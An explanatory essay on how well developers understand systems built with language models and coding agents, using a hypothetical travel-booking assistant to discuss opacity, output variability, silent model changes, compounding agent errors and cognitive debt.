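# How well builders understand the AI-driven systems they build

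## What it means for a builder to understand a system

Developers spend much of their working time trying to understand code, and researchers have studied how they do it since the late 1970s, in a field called program comprehension. For most of that time, the code was text that a person had written, and a patient reader could in principle follow all of it.

Large language models have changed that in two ways. A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers learned from text, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Developers now build these models into their programs, so part of the program has no source code to explain its behaviour. They also use models to write the rest of the program, so it may contain source code that nobody has read. A builder, meaning the person or team that makes a system and is responsible for it, can therefore ship something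 that works without being able to explain how.

Both practices are now common. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, cite a 2025 count by GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, of 700,000 new projects that send requests to language models, up 178% in a year. According to GitHub's yearly report, *Octoverse* (2026), more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on the site began with an AI agent's draft in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, notes that this is a share of pull requests, not of lines of code, and that GitHub treats it as a minimum because it can count only the agents it detects. Of the agent drafts, 87% touch more than one file, compared with 79% of other pull requests.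 These figures don't measure understanding, since some of the people who accepted those drafts will have read every line.

### A travel-booking assistant

Liang and colleagues open their paper with a developer named Peter, who is writing a Python chatbot that helps customers book travel. Peter includes an instruction in his program that begins "You are a friendly and helpful travel agent" and continues with a sentence about booking hotels and flights. When a customer starts a conversation, the program fetches that customer's record from a database, adds it after the instruction, sends the whole text to one of OpenAI's models and displays the reply.

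The instruction is an embedded prompt, which is natural-language text stored in a program and sent to a model each time the program runs. The harness is the ordinary code around the model. It assembles the prompt, looks up the customer and handles the reply.

Suppose Peter then lets the assistant make bookings itself. The harness now runs the model in a loop. The model outputs an action, such as a hotel search. The harness carries out the search and adds the results to the text, and the model outputs the next action, and so on until it has booked a room. A model run in a loop like this is an agent. A coding agent works the same way, but its tools are for reading files, editing them and running programs.

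Suppose also that Peter did not write the harness. He described it to a coding agent, which produced a few thousand lines in an afternoon. He tried some bookings, they went through, and he put the assistant on the company's website.

### Three tests

Whether Peter understands his own system depends on what counts as understanding. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, points out that hardly any experiment on code comprehension defines the term. Researchers set participants a task and treat whatever it measures as comprehension. Few studies have compared the common measures, and most of those found no correlation between them, so a developer who does well on one may do poorly on another. Wyrich proposes a definition that is partly a matter of degree: the "degree of accomplishment in inferring the meaning of source code". *GazePrinter* (2026), a study of how novices find their way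 around an unfamiliar codebase, adopts this definition and distinguishes it from the wider idea of program comprehension, which can include architecture, documentation and diagrams. The wider idea is the relevant one for Peter, since much of what his assistant does depends on an English sentence and a customer database.

For a builder, understanding a system consists of three abilities. The first is predicting what the system will do. Peter should be able to say, before trying it, what happens if a customer asks for a room on a date that has already passed. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) treats failed predictions, where someone makes a change and gets a result they didn't expect, as one of the more reliable symptoms of missing understanding.

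The second ability is to explain why the system did what it did, including both the causes and the reasons. Suppose the harness cancels unpaid bookings after twenty minutes. Peter can explain the cause by finding the line that cancels them, but that line does not record whether twenty minutes is a hotel's contractual limit or a number the coding agent made up. Wyrich's history of the field includes an early version of this point, Letovsky's argument in the 1980s that a programmer's mental model should contain the program's goals, its implementation, and the links between them.

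The third is to change the system safely, for instance by adding train tickets without breaking hotel bookings. This depends heavily on explanation. Wyrich describes work by Littman and colleagues, also from the 1980s, who distinguished knowing what a program's parts do from knowing how the parts interact while it runs. Some of the programmers they studied traced the flow of data through the whole program before changing it, and others read only what seemed relevant. Those who traced the data flow gained both kinds of knowledge and modified the program more successfully.

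Builders of systems that use models often have one of these abilities without another. Someone who has read a thousand of the assistant's conversations may predict its replies quite well and still be unable to explain why the model produces them.

### Checking and relying

Verification means checking that a system behaves as its builder requires, and a builder can do it with almost no understanding of the system. Peter could script two hundred bookings, confirm that each one lands in the right city on the right night, and learn nothing about how the harness works. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 blog posts, company articles and similar sources on the loss of understanding in AI-assisted development. One complaint it records is that developers cannot explain a function of their own that passes all its tests. Because the review looked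 for such complaints, it cannot show how common they are, and it gives no estimate.

Verification still depends partly on understanding, because a test encodes somebody's idea of correct behaviour. Storey notes that tests may pass while the product does the wrong thing. Peter's two hundred bookings will not test any requirement he did not think of when he wrote them.

Reliance means acting on a system's output, or shipping it, without independently working out whether it is right. Peter relied on the coding agent when he put the harness online after a few trial bookings. He also relies on the Python interpreter, which he has never inspected, and nobody would criticise him for that. Whether it is sensible to rely on something depends on its track record and on how much harm an error would do. Comprehension is one way to judge these, but there are others, such as looking at a long history of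 other people's use.

### Two ways to lose understanding, and one bad booking

Peter has lost understanding in two places. The model is an opaque component, meaning he cannot work out its behaviour by inspecting it. He can follow his program only as far as the line that sends the prompt. Liang and colleagues stress that the model is also non-deterministic, so the same prompt may get a different reply the next time. Peter cannot remove either property by being more diligent.

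The harness, by contrast, is ordinary code that a competent programmer could learn thoroughly in a free week, but nobody has. Storey's explanation is that writing code by hand, even badly, forces the writer to form at least a partial picture of how it works, while a developer can accept generated code without forming one. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) point out in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* that developers can now fail to understand code they produced a few minutes ago, whereas this used to happen with code that other people had written or that they themselves had written and forgotten.

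Now something goes wrong. A customer planning a holiday in San José, Costa Rica, receives a confirmed, non-refundable room in San Jose, California. There are at least four places to look:

- the prompt, which may contain no instruction about cities that share a name
- the model or its settings: perhaps the prompt does have such an instruction and this particular reply did not follow it, or perhaps Peter switched to a cheaper model last week
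- the retrieved data, if the customer's record still has an old Californian address in it
- the harness, which may pass the city to the hotel search and drop the country, or may shorten long conversations and have cut the message that mentioned Costa Rica

Each of these possible causes leads to the same wrong booking, and the range of causes is realistic. Liang and colleagues watched eight developers, all graduate students, revise embedded prompts and saw faults that came from outside the prompt, which they say the research literature does not widely acknowledge. One participant's video game agent misbehaved because the surrounding code passed it game data that included hidden levels. The study is small, but it is enough to show that such faults occur.

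A developer who knew the harness would print the exact text the model received during the conversation. If "Costa Rica" is missing, the fault is in whatever assembled the text. If it is there, the developer would compare the model's output with the request that reached the hotel's site, because a difference again points to the harness. Studying the prompt and the model is worthwhile only if both checks find no problem. Peter should then rerun the conversation many times, since a single rerun proves little when the output varies.

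Peter doesn't know where his harness assembles the prompt, or whether it does so in one place or three. He can start reading the code now, while an angry customer waits, or he can ask the coding agent for an explanation that he would struggle to check.

So the two losses make each other worse. A developer would use the harness to isolate the model's contribution to a fault, but Peter can't. The model's variability also makes bugs in the harness easy to miss. Peter might add "always confirm the country" to the prompt, see the next five bookings come out right, and close the complaint, while the code that shortens long conversations still cuts them in the same place.

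### How much understanding is enough

Developers worked with systems they only partly understood long before AI. Storey observes that they have always struggled with libraries (packages of ready-made code) that they did not fully understand, and have copied solutions from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow without understanding them. Case studies from the 1980s found that no single developer understands all of a large system. Tavantzis and colleagues also accept that understanding is partial. They conclude that a gap in one person's knowledge is harmless as long as someone else on the team can fill it, and that what matters is whether the team together understands enough to do its work.

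How well a builder needs to understand a system therefore depends on what it will be used for and for how long. Peter may already understand his assistant well enough if it is a demonstration for Friday's meeting that will be deleted on Monday, but he almost certainly doesn't if it charges credit cards and he will maintain it for three years.

Storey describes a student team in a university entrepreneurship course that built its product quickly but had stalled by the eighth week because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code. Storey, who taught the course, concluded that the larger problem was that nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together. They had lost what the computer scientist Peter Naur called the theory of the system. This is a single anecdote, and Storey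 allows that the code may have been messy too, but it shows how a team can understand enough to add features in week three and too little to change them in week eight. Storey thinks AI lets such a gap in understanding open faster and makes it harder to notice.

### Cognitive debt

People have come to call this gap cognitive debt, by analogy with technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in code create later. Tavantzis and colleagues' working definition is the accumulated gap between how well a person or team understands the software and how well they need to understand it for "current or future software engineering work."

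The definition compares two quantities, and a change in either can change the debt. Peter's debt can grow without any change to the program, for example if the one colleague who knew the payment code resigns, or if the company decides to offer refunds, which means changing code he has never looked at. The word "future" makes the definition hard to apply, because nobody can list the work a system will need in two years, so nobody can measure the whole debt. Oertel and colleagues avoid this problem with a narrower definition. They define individual cognitive debt as a person's insufficient comprehension for performing a specific task, which an experimenter can test by setting that task.

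Other authors use the same words for rather different things, several of which Oertel and colleagues collect:

- Kosmyna and colleagues, who recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays, applied the term to reduced mental engagement among those who used ChatGPT.
- Choudhuri and colleagues, after surveying 299 science and engineering students, described a cycle in which handing work to AI weakens the ability to do it alone, which leads to handing over more.
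- For Storey the debt belongs to a team and a project. It is the erosion, over time, of the shared understanding that lets people change a system safely.
- A focus group of 22 people run by van Heesch and colleagues saw it as a risk to an organisation, which accepts responsibility for parts of a system it does not fully understand. They kept this separate from any decline in skill.

Comprehension debt usually means the gap between the code that exists and the code that one developer understands, although some writers use it as a synonym for cognitive debt. In the sources that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed, verification debt means approving changes without having read them fully, and intent debt means losing the record of why people made decisions.

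The differences matter when someone cites evidence. A recording of brain activity during essay writing is weak evidence of whether Peter's team can add refunds. Peter might also have lost none of his programming skill and still have a lot of cognitive debt on a harness he has never opened.

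## Why reading the source does not explain a program built on a model

Suppose Peter finds that free week and reads every line of his harness. He learns where it assembles the prompt, when it shortens a long conversation and which function calls the hotel search. He still cannot predict what the assistant will tell a customer, because the model writes the replies.

Philosophers of science met a version of this problem before chatbots existed, when scientists came to depend on computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to check by hand. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) counts the steps that turn an input into an output among these elements. Opacity therefore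 depends on the person and the time. For example, the harness was opaque to Peter last week but isn't now. Humphreys used a stronger term, essential opacity, for processes that a person could never fully know, given human limits.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, split the missing knowledge into two parts, access to the steps and the ability to survey them, which means checking them all in a finite time. Peter rents his model from OpenAI and has neither. If he switched to an open-weight model, whose learned numbers anyone can download, he would gain access but still be unable to survey the steps.

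Durán and Formanek also discuss an objection from Julian Newman, who argued that opacity results from poor software engineering and that well-designed software isn't opaque. That is a fair explanation of the opacity in Peter's harness, but not of the opacity in the model.

### Behaviour stored in weights

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates several things people might mean when they call a model understandable. The strictest is that a person could simulate it, using the input and the model's numbers (its weights) to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Language models are far too large for this. To produce one token, which is a word or a piece of one, a typical model does roughly one multiplication for each weight. At one multiplication per second, a person would need more than 300 years to produce a single token with a model of 10 billion weights.

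A weaker requirement is that a person could decompose the model into parts that each have their own explanation. Lipton's example is a decision tree in which one branch covers all patients with blood pressure above some value. Peter's harness meets this requirement because he can point to the line that cancels unpaid bookings after twenty minutes. But if the model tends to read "San Jose" as the city in California, no line contains that tendency. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) describes Humphreys's later account, in which this happens because a neural network's representations are implicit and distributed, so a concept is spread over many numbers that mean nothing individually.

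Lipton's remaining option is to explain an output afterwards without showing how the model works, much as people give reasons for their decisions without knowing what their neurons did. Such explanations can be useful, but if Peter asks the model why it chose California, the answer is another output of the same opaque process, and he can't check it against the weights. Interpretability researchers are trying to find better explanations in the network itself.

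Knowing how the supplier trained the model doesn't help much either. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that the training procedure is quite transparent, and that students in a first machine learning course often have to program parts of it. The procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce a measured error. Someone can follow every step without knowing how the trained model will answer a question about Costa Rica.

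Lipton cautions that a large enough decision tree or list of rules may be harder to follow than a small neural network. The same goes for a very large program, though a person can study the parts of written code separately.

### Outputs that vary between runs

To choose its next token, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the scores affect the probabilities. If token i has score z_i, its probability is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j.

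Suppose the model is choosing between "Costa Rica" and "California", treated here as single tokens, and the right one scores 2 points higher. The model picks the wrong one about 12% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 2% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the higher score always wins, so a builder might expect a temperature of zero to make the output repeatable.

In practice this doesn't work, because the scores shift. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size changes with the load. Computers round numbers as they add them, and a different batch size can change the order of the additions. This changes the results slightly, sometimes enough to change which token scores highest. Peter's output therefore depends partly on how many other people are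 using the same server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode for SGLang, a program for running models, that makes results repeatable but is 34% slower on average. Whoever runs the server decides whether to use it.

In an agent, one changed token can change the rest of the run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 real software issues, with three open-weight models and two harnesses, for 60,000 runs. Under identical settings, the share of issues an agent solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its worst and best runs, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. One agent solved 52.9% of the issues at least once in five tries, but only 15.5%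 on all five.

Those models are weaker than today's best, whose answers vary less. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average fell to 85.8%. These aren't everyday error rates, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of wrong answers were mistakes in reading images. On the text-only families, the nine best models got all sixteen answers right 83% to 97% of the time.

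Liang and colleagues listed 50 questions developers need to answer when they change a prompt. They expect that several can never be fully answered, even with better tools, for the reasons above.

### Sensitivity to wording

Peter writes his instructions in English, and he would reasonably expect two sentences with the same meaning to have the same effect. With early language models, they often had very different effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompts that differed only in formatting, such as separators and capital letters.

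The effect has shrunk a lot. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. Typos and spacing changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by up to 6.5 points on average, while paraphrases lowered it by 0.4. GPT-5, with most of its reasoning switched off, lost 9.3 and 5.7 points respectively. Both models date from 2025. A single kind of alteration changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases, so a builder who picks a model by its leaderboard rank is partly picking it for how well it suits the leaderboard's phrasing.

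Rewording a prompt changes a model's behaviour in some cases but not in others. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 reworded decision problems and found no statistically reliable shift in the choice it measured. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to pick the twenty most important genes from a table, using two prompts with nearly the same meaning. Some models gave almost the same list every time they saw one prompt, but a very different list for the other. The two prompts differed a little in emphasis, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, if Peter runs one prompt a hundred times and gets the same answer each time, he still doesn't know what a small edit to the prompt would do.

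### Entanglement and underspecification

Programmers usually control the effects of a change by putting boundaries in their code. An edit to the function that formats dates, for example, can affect only the code that calls it. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) argues that learned systems have no such boundaries, a problem it calls entanglement and sums up as "changing anything changes everything".

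They were writing about older kinds of model, but their point also applies well to embedded prompts. Every token in a prompt can influence every token of the reply. When Peter adds "always confirm the country", he may also change how the assistant talks about refunds, and he can't tell whether he has by reading the prompt. Suppliers have the same problem on a larger scale. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that further training typically alters all of a model's weights, and that training in one subject is known to change answers in others.

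The effect of a setting also depends on the model. Kelly and colleagues reran their test with the models' reasoning effort turned down. GPT-6 Astra lost 2.5 points on the sixteen-answer measure, while GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, lost at least 18. A builder who had found that low effort was a harmless way to save money would have had to test it again after upgrading.

D'Amour and colleagues described a related problem, underspecification, in 2020. The same training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but have learned different patterns from the training data, and these models behave differently only when conditions change. Changing the random numbers that start the training can be enough to produce these differences. A test score is therefore a weaker guide to which model to use than it seems.

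Recent comparisons between suppliers may show something similar, though these models differ in much more than their random numbers. Kelly and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6 Astra tied at 96.8% on single tries. On the sixteen-answer measure, Neon led on mathematical and rule-following questions, 97.5% to 92.5%, and Astra led on reasoning and language, 88.9% to 83.3%. Chance could account for both gaps, since the first group had 40 families of questions and the second had 18.

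### A different model behind the same name

Peter's program requests a model by name, but he cannot directly check which model responds. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes substitution, where a supplier serves a different model, from drift, where the supplier regards the model as the same but part of its configuration has changed. Substitution can happen openly. For example, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash while Kelly and colleagues were preparing their study, and requests for it now go to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Drift is harder to notice. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), suppliers update weights, safety policies and serving systems without changing the address that programs call.

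*AI Assurance* (2026) gives an invented example of a travel assistant whose prompt tells it to list non-stop flights first. It does so for months, but after an unannounced update it occasionally doesn't. No error appears, and weeks pass before anyone works out why satisfaction scores are falling.

Chauvin and colleagues tried to measure how often such changes happen. Every hour for more than four months in 2025, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services from ten suppliers and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. These probabilities normally vary from hour to hour, so the researchers flagged only jumps far outside a service's usual range. They found 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per service per year. None occurred among OpenAI's 19 services, and 34 affected open-weight models, which users might have expected to be the most stable.

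No supplier confirmed any of the changes. Two replied that they couldn't share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly. The method would detect a harmless hardware upgrade as well as a new model, so it can't show whether a change would matter to anyone. The result is good evidence that silent changes happen, but weak evidence that they do much damage. The result is mildly reassuring for Peter, who uses OpenAI.

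### Errors over many steps

An agent strings many outputs together, so a small error rate per step can become a large one over the whole run. If each of N steps is right with probability p, and the steps are independent, the whole run is right with probability p^N. At 98% per step, a run of ten steps succeeds about 82% of the time, and a run of fifty about 36%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same formula to show that small gains in accuracy can make much longer tasks feasible. An agent can take ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its chance of a perfect run falls to s, where p is its accuracy per step. That chance falls to 50% after about 34 steps at 98% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes tasks ten times longer feasible.

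The number of possible paths also grows quickly. An agent with five tools can use them in 5^10, or 9,765,625, different sequences over ten steps, so Peter can't test them all. In practice, agents use very few of these sequences. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and describes a pattern in which repeated runs call the same tools in the same order but with different inputs. This makes an agent more predictable than the count suggests, but it wouldn't have helped the customer bound for San José, because that run could have called the right tools in the right order and still used the wrong city.

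The bigger weakness of the arithmetic is its assumption that errors are independent. The table keeps the average error rate at 2% per step and changes only how the errors are distributed.

| How the errors fall | Ten steps all right | Fifty steps all right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 82% | 36% |
| All in the same 2% of runs | 98% | 98% |
| Never two in the same run | 80% | 0% |
| Independently, with a majority vote of three tries per step | 99% | 94% |
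| As above, but half of the errors recur on every try | 90% | 60% |

If the assistant handled most customers perfectly and got everything wrong for the few with ambiguous cities, all the errors would fall in the same runs. At the opposite extreme, forty-nine steps are flawless and the fiftieth always fails, so the average accuracy per step is still 98% but no run succeeds. *LEAD* (2026) found that errors in long reasoning tasks concentrate on a few hard steps, which makes this second case more plausible than it may seem. Knowing this helps a builder who can find those steps, but the average alone does not reveal the pattern.

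Voting helps because two of three tries rarely go wrong together, provided the tries are independent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) completed its task by splitting it into the smallest possible pieces and correcting errors at each. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) used repetition similarly to get a model through 196 dependent steps of computing a file checksum. Voting works only if the right answer to each step is likely and no wrong answer is more likely. Both tasks also have a precise right answer at every step, unlike a request such as "find this customer a nice hotel."

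A model repeats some errors on every try, so voting cannot remove them. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes these errors to gaps in the model's knowledge. In Kelly and colleagues' test, questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts accounted for about half of the shortfall on the sixteen-answer measure. Asking a different model may not help either, since 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant in one family of questions.

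An agent can also make a mistake, notice it and recover. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. Suppose that at each step a clean run has a 2% chance of going wrong, and a contaminated run has a 30% chance of recovering and a 10% chance of failing irreversibly. Then about 79% of fifty-step runs avoid irreversible failure, although only 36% avoid mistakes altogether. Under these assumptions, the outcome depends mostly on how well the system detects errors and recovers from them. Peter could improve this by having the harness compare the hotel's country with the customer's request before it pays, without needing to understand the language model.

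### Relying on a model without explaining it

If such checks work, Peter may not need an explanation of the model. The philosopher Alex London made this argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was effective.

Durán and Formanek make a similar argument about simulations. They say that nobody can survey the steps, so the grounds for trust have to come from outside the process. They name four: verification and validation, tests of whether results hold up when conditions vary, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. A builder can gather all four without looking inside the model. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) also accepts that one can trust a method without first understanding it.

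Ratti adds that control comes in degrees. Scientists gain more of it as they become better able to establish that a system meets their standards and to trace how it reached a result. Humphreys feared that machine learning would push people out of science. Ratti replies that even when scientists cannot follow the network, they keep meaningful control over other parts of the system, much as Peter still controls his prompt, data and checks.

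A record of reliability covers only conditions like those in which it was collected. Lipton describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk, which was correct in the hospital data because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have lost the treatment that made the prediction true. Testing the model on more records like these would only have confirmed the pattern.

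The comparison with aspirin also weakens here, because aspirin is the same molecule every year. Peter's record belongs to one version of the model, one prompt, one harness and one mix of customers, and any of these can change, sometimes without his knowledge. The argument from reliability is convincing for a system that stays the same and keeps doing the same job, but each change weakens it. If Peter adds train tickets, his two hundred good hotel bookings are some evidence that the system will book trains correctly too. He can't tell from the weights how strong that evidence is, so he will have to test train bookings.

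## Arguments about what people lose, and do not lose, by relying on AI to build

Peter loses very little by not reading the model's weights, since he couldn't learn much from them. His harness is ordinary code, though, and people disagree about whether he loses anything important by not reading it. Two of the main arguments that he does lose something important are about forty years old and were originally about staff turnover and factory control rooms.

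### Programs as theories

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' own knowledge, and that code and documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part of the code corresponds to in the world, why it is the way it is, and how best to fit in an unplanned change.

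Naur's evidence was two cases that he had seen himself or heard about from people involved. In one, group A had written a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can execute, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the annotated code, long design documents and group A's personal advice. Even so, in several major cases its members proposed additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had, although the documents discussed those facilities at length. Group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design, which helped group B get the compiler it wanted. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years its original structure was still visible, but a mass of unrelated additions had made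 that structure useless.

The other case is a 200,000-line system for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for years, since the design stage. They relied on what they already knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran individual installations had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, but regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily.

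Naur concluded that documents can't carry a theory, so newcomers have to learn it by working closely with people who have it. In his terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and people can see that it is dead only when someone asks for a change. Storey drew on this idea when she first wrote about cognitive debt. Peter's harness is a stranger case than a dead program, because no person ever had its theory.

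Two cases are weak evidence for a general law. The programmers who struggled had also spent less time with the software, which may explain their difficulty as much as the limits of documents do. Naur went further and called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a theory from documentation alone. He argued that a programmer making a change has to recognise how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and that nobody can write this judgement down as rules. This was a reasonable objection to the rule-based programming methods of 1985. But a language model doesn't work from written rules either, so his argument doesn't show whether a coding agent could recognise such resemblances.

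Naur advised that a new team should usually throw a dead program away and write its own. Coding agents have made this much easier, and Storey lists reimplementation among the ways to repair cognitive debt. However, Naur expected the new team to acquire a theory by solving the problem from scratch. If an agent writes Peter's second harness too, he could still lack a theory of the new program.

### The ironies of automation

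*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is more concerned with people who understood a system and then lost that understanding than with those who never acquired it, who were Naur's main concern. Bainbridge, a psychologist, studied the operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

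Operators who used to run a plant by hand gradually lose the physical skill once they only watch it. Their knowledge fades too, because people retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the results. They also lack a sense of what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. Operators who only monitor the plant usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation, even though their skills have declined.

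Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly equipped to say which of the computer's decisions are wrong.

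The parallel with coding agents is fairly close. Peter approves one change after another, most of them fine, and his approval can become as much a formality as the operator's log. Then a bug appears that the agent can't fix, and he has to debug code he hasn't been working on. A practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues likewise says that supervising Anthropic's Claude takes the coding skills that overusing it may weaken.

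Bainbridge also reported a worry that later operators of automated plants could not be expected to have the skills the first operators had learned by running the plants manually. Developers who have written code by hand for fifteen years are like those first operators, but someone who starts programming now may not get that practice.

Software failures, however, are usually easier to recover from than failures in a chemical plant or an aircraft. Bainbridge says that a system should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. Peter can switch off bookings, ask customers to phone, and spend the afternoon reading code, whereas a pilot has to keep flying. He can also ask an agent to find the fault. As agents improve, he will have to deal with fewer faults himself, but he will get less practice for those that remain. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems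 might for this reason need the greatest investment in training. She suggested, among other things, letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. We can't tell from her argument how quickly programming skill fades, or how much of it a developer will still need.

### Three kinds of debt

A developer can keep all of their skill and still not know what a particular program is for. Storey's "triple debt" model separates this problem from the others:

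- Technical debt is in the code, and limits how the system can change.
- Cognitive debt is in people, and limits how well they can reason about a change.
- Intent debt is in records such as specifications, tests and design documents. When these leave out the goals, constraints and reasons behind a system, neither people nor agents can tell what it is supposed to do.

The unexplained twenty-minute limit on unpaid bookings is an example of intent debt. Even if the code is clean, Peter can't tell whether it's all right to change the limit to thirty minutes.

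Each debt can add to the others. When reasons aren't recorded, newcomers misunderstand the system. People who misunderstand it make poor changes, which make the code harder to understand, and they can't record reasons they don't know. Storey expects AI to help with technical debt, by cleaning up code and writing tests, while making the other two debts grow faster. A team's code could therefore improve while the team understands it less. Intent debt may also be the hardest to reduce. A team can tidy old code at any time, but it may never recover a reason that everyone has forgotten, and if the coding agent picked the twenty minutes, there may be no human reason to recover.

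In *Cognitive Tours*, Storey (2026) describes building a tool that helps developers record how a system works and why. In one evening of AI-assisted work, she saved more than 20 sets of changes without recording any of her decisions in the tool. The next day, an AI-assisted check found that one decision contradicted the project's design records. A new colleague who trusted those records would have believed the opposite of what the code did. One person's lapse is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it suggests that AI can help fill gaps in the records as well as create them, although Storey still had to supply the reasons herself.

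Michael Würsch and others objected that cognitive debt is just poor engineering discipline, since clear specifications, careful reviews and good documentation should prevent it. Storey agrees in principle but replies that AI has changed the incentives, because producing code now takes so little effort that a system can outgrow its team's understanding unless the team deliberately limits its growth. If so, a team that limits how fast it accepts changes should avoid much of the debt, but would also give up some of the speed it adopted AI for.

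### Does reliance feed on itself?

Several researchers have proposed that the loss of understanding reinforces itself. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026) describes a spiral in which language models produce more code and reduce people's understanding of it, which leads them to use the models more. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, based on interviews with 11 contributors to scientific software. The interviews ended in June 2024, before coding models were common in that field, and included no direct questions about AI. Tavantzis and colleagues suggest a similar loop, in which developers who don't understand their systems depend more on AI for decisions they can't evaluate, but say that it "remains to be investigated".

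These spirals concern a particular system. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person's general skill at some kind of task. Skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance, and p is the share of tasks the person hands to AI. Practice raises skill and delegation lowers it. The person delegates more whenever the AI does better work than they do, and less when it does worse:

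dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

Here a is the AI's skill, Δ is how strongly skill fades without practice, and κ is how quickly habits change.

If p, the share of tasks a person delegates, stays constant, skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp) instead of spiraling. With Δ = 2, it settles at 0.67 for someone who delegates a fifth of their tasks and at 0.33 for someone who delegates half.

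When p responds to results, almost everyone drifts toward either full skill and no delegation or no skill and total delegation, depending on where they start. Suppose Δ = 2 and both the person and the AI have a skill of 0.5. The person ends up with no skill if they start by delegating more than a third of their tasks, and with full skill if they start by delegating less. A better AI lowers this threshold. Someone with a skill of 0.8 could start by delegating at least a third of their tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5 and still end up fully skilled. If the AI's skill is also 0.8, they end up with no skill if they start by delegating more than 11%.

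The model is less alarming than it first appears because it assumes that a person who never uses AI eventually becomes perfect, so any imperfect AI has to look worse in the long run. Even a person at the low-skill extreme produces work as good as the AI's, which may be better than most people would ever manage alone. Huang and Vishnoi say that they wanted to describe possible patterns and did not calibrate the model to real behaviour. It shows that a spiral can follow from simple assumptions, but it can't be used to estimate how many developers are in one.

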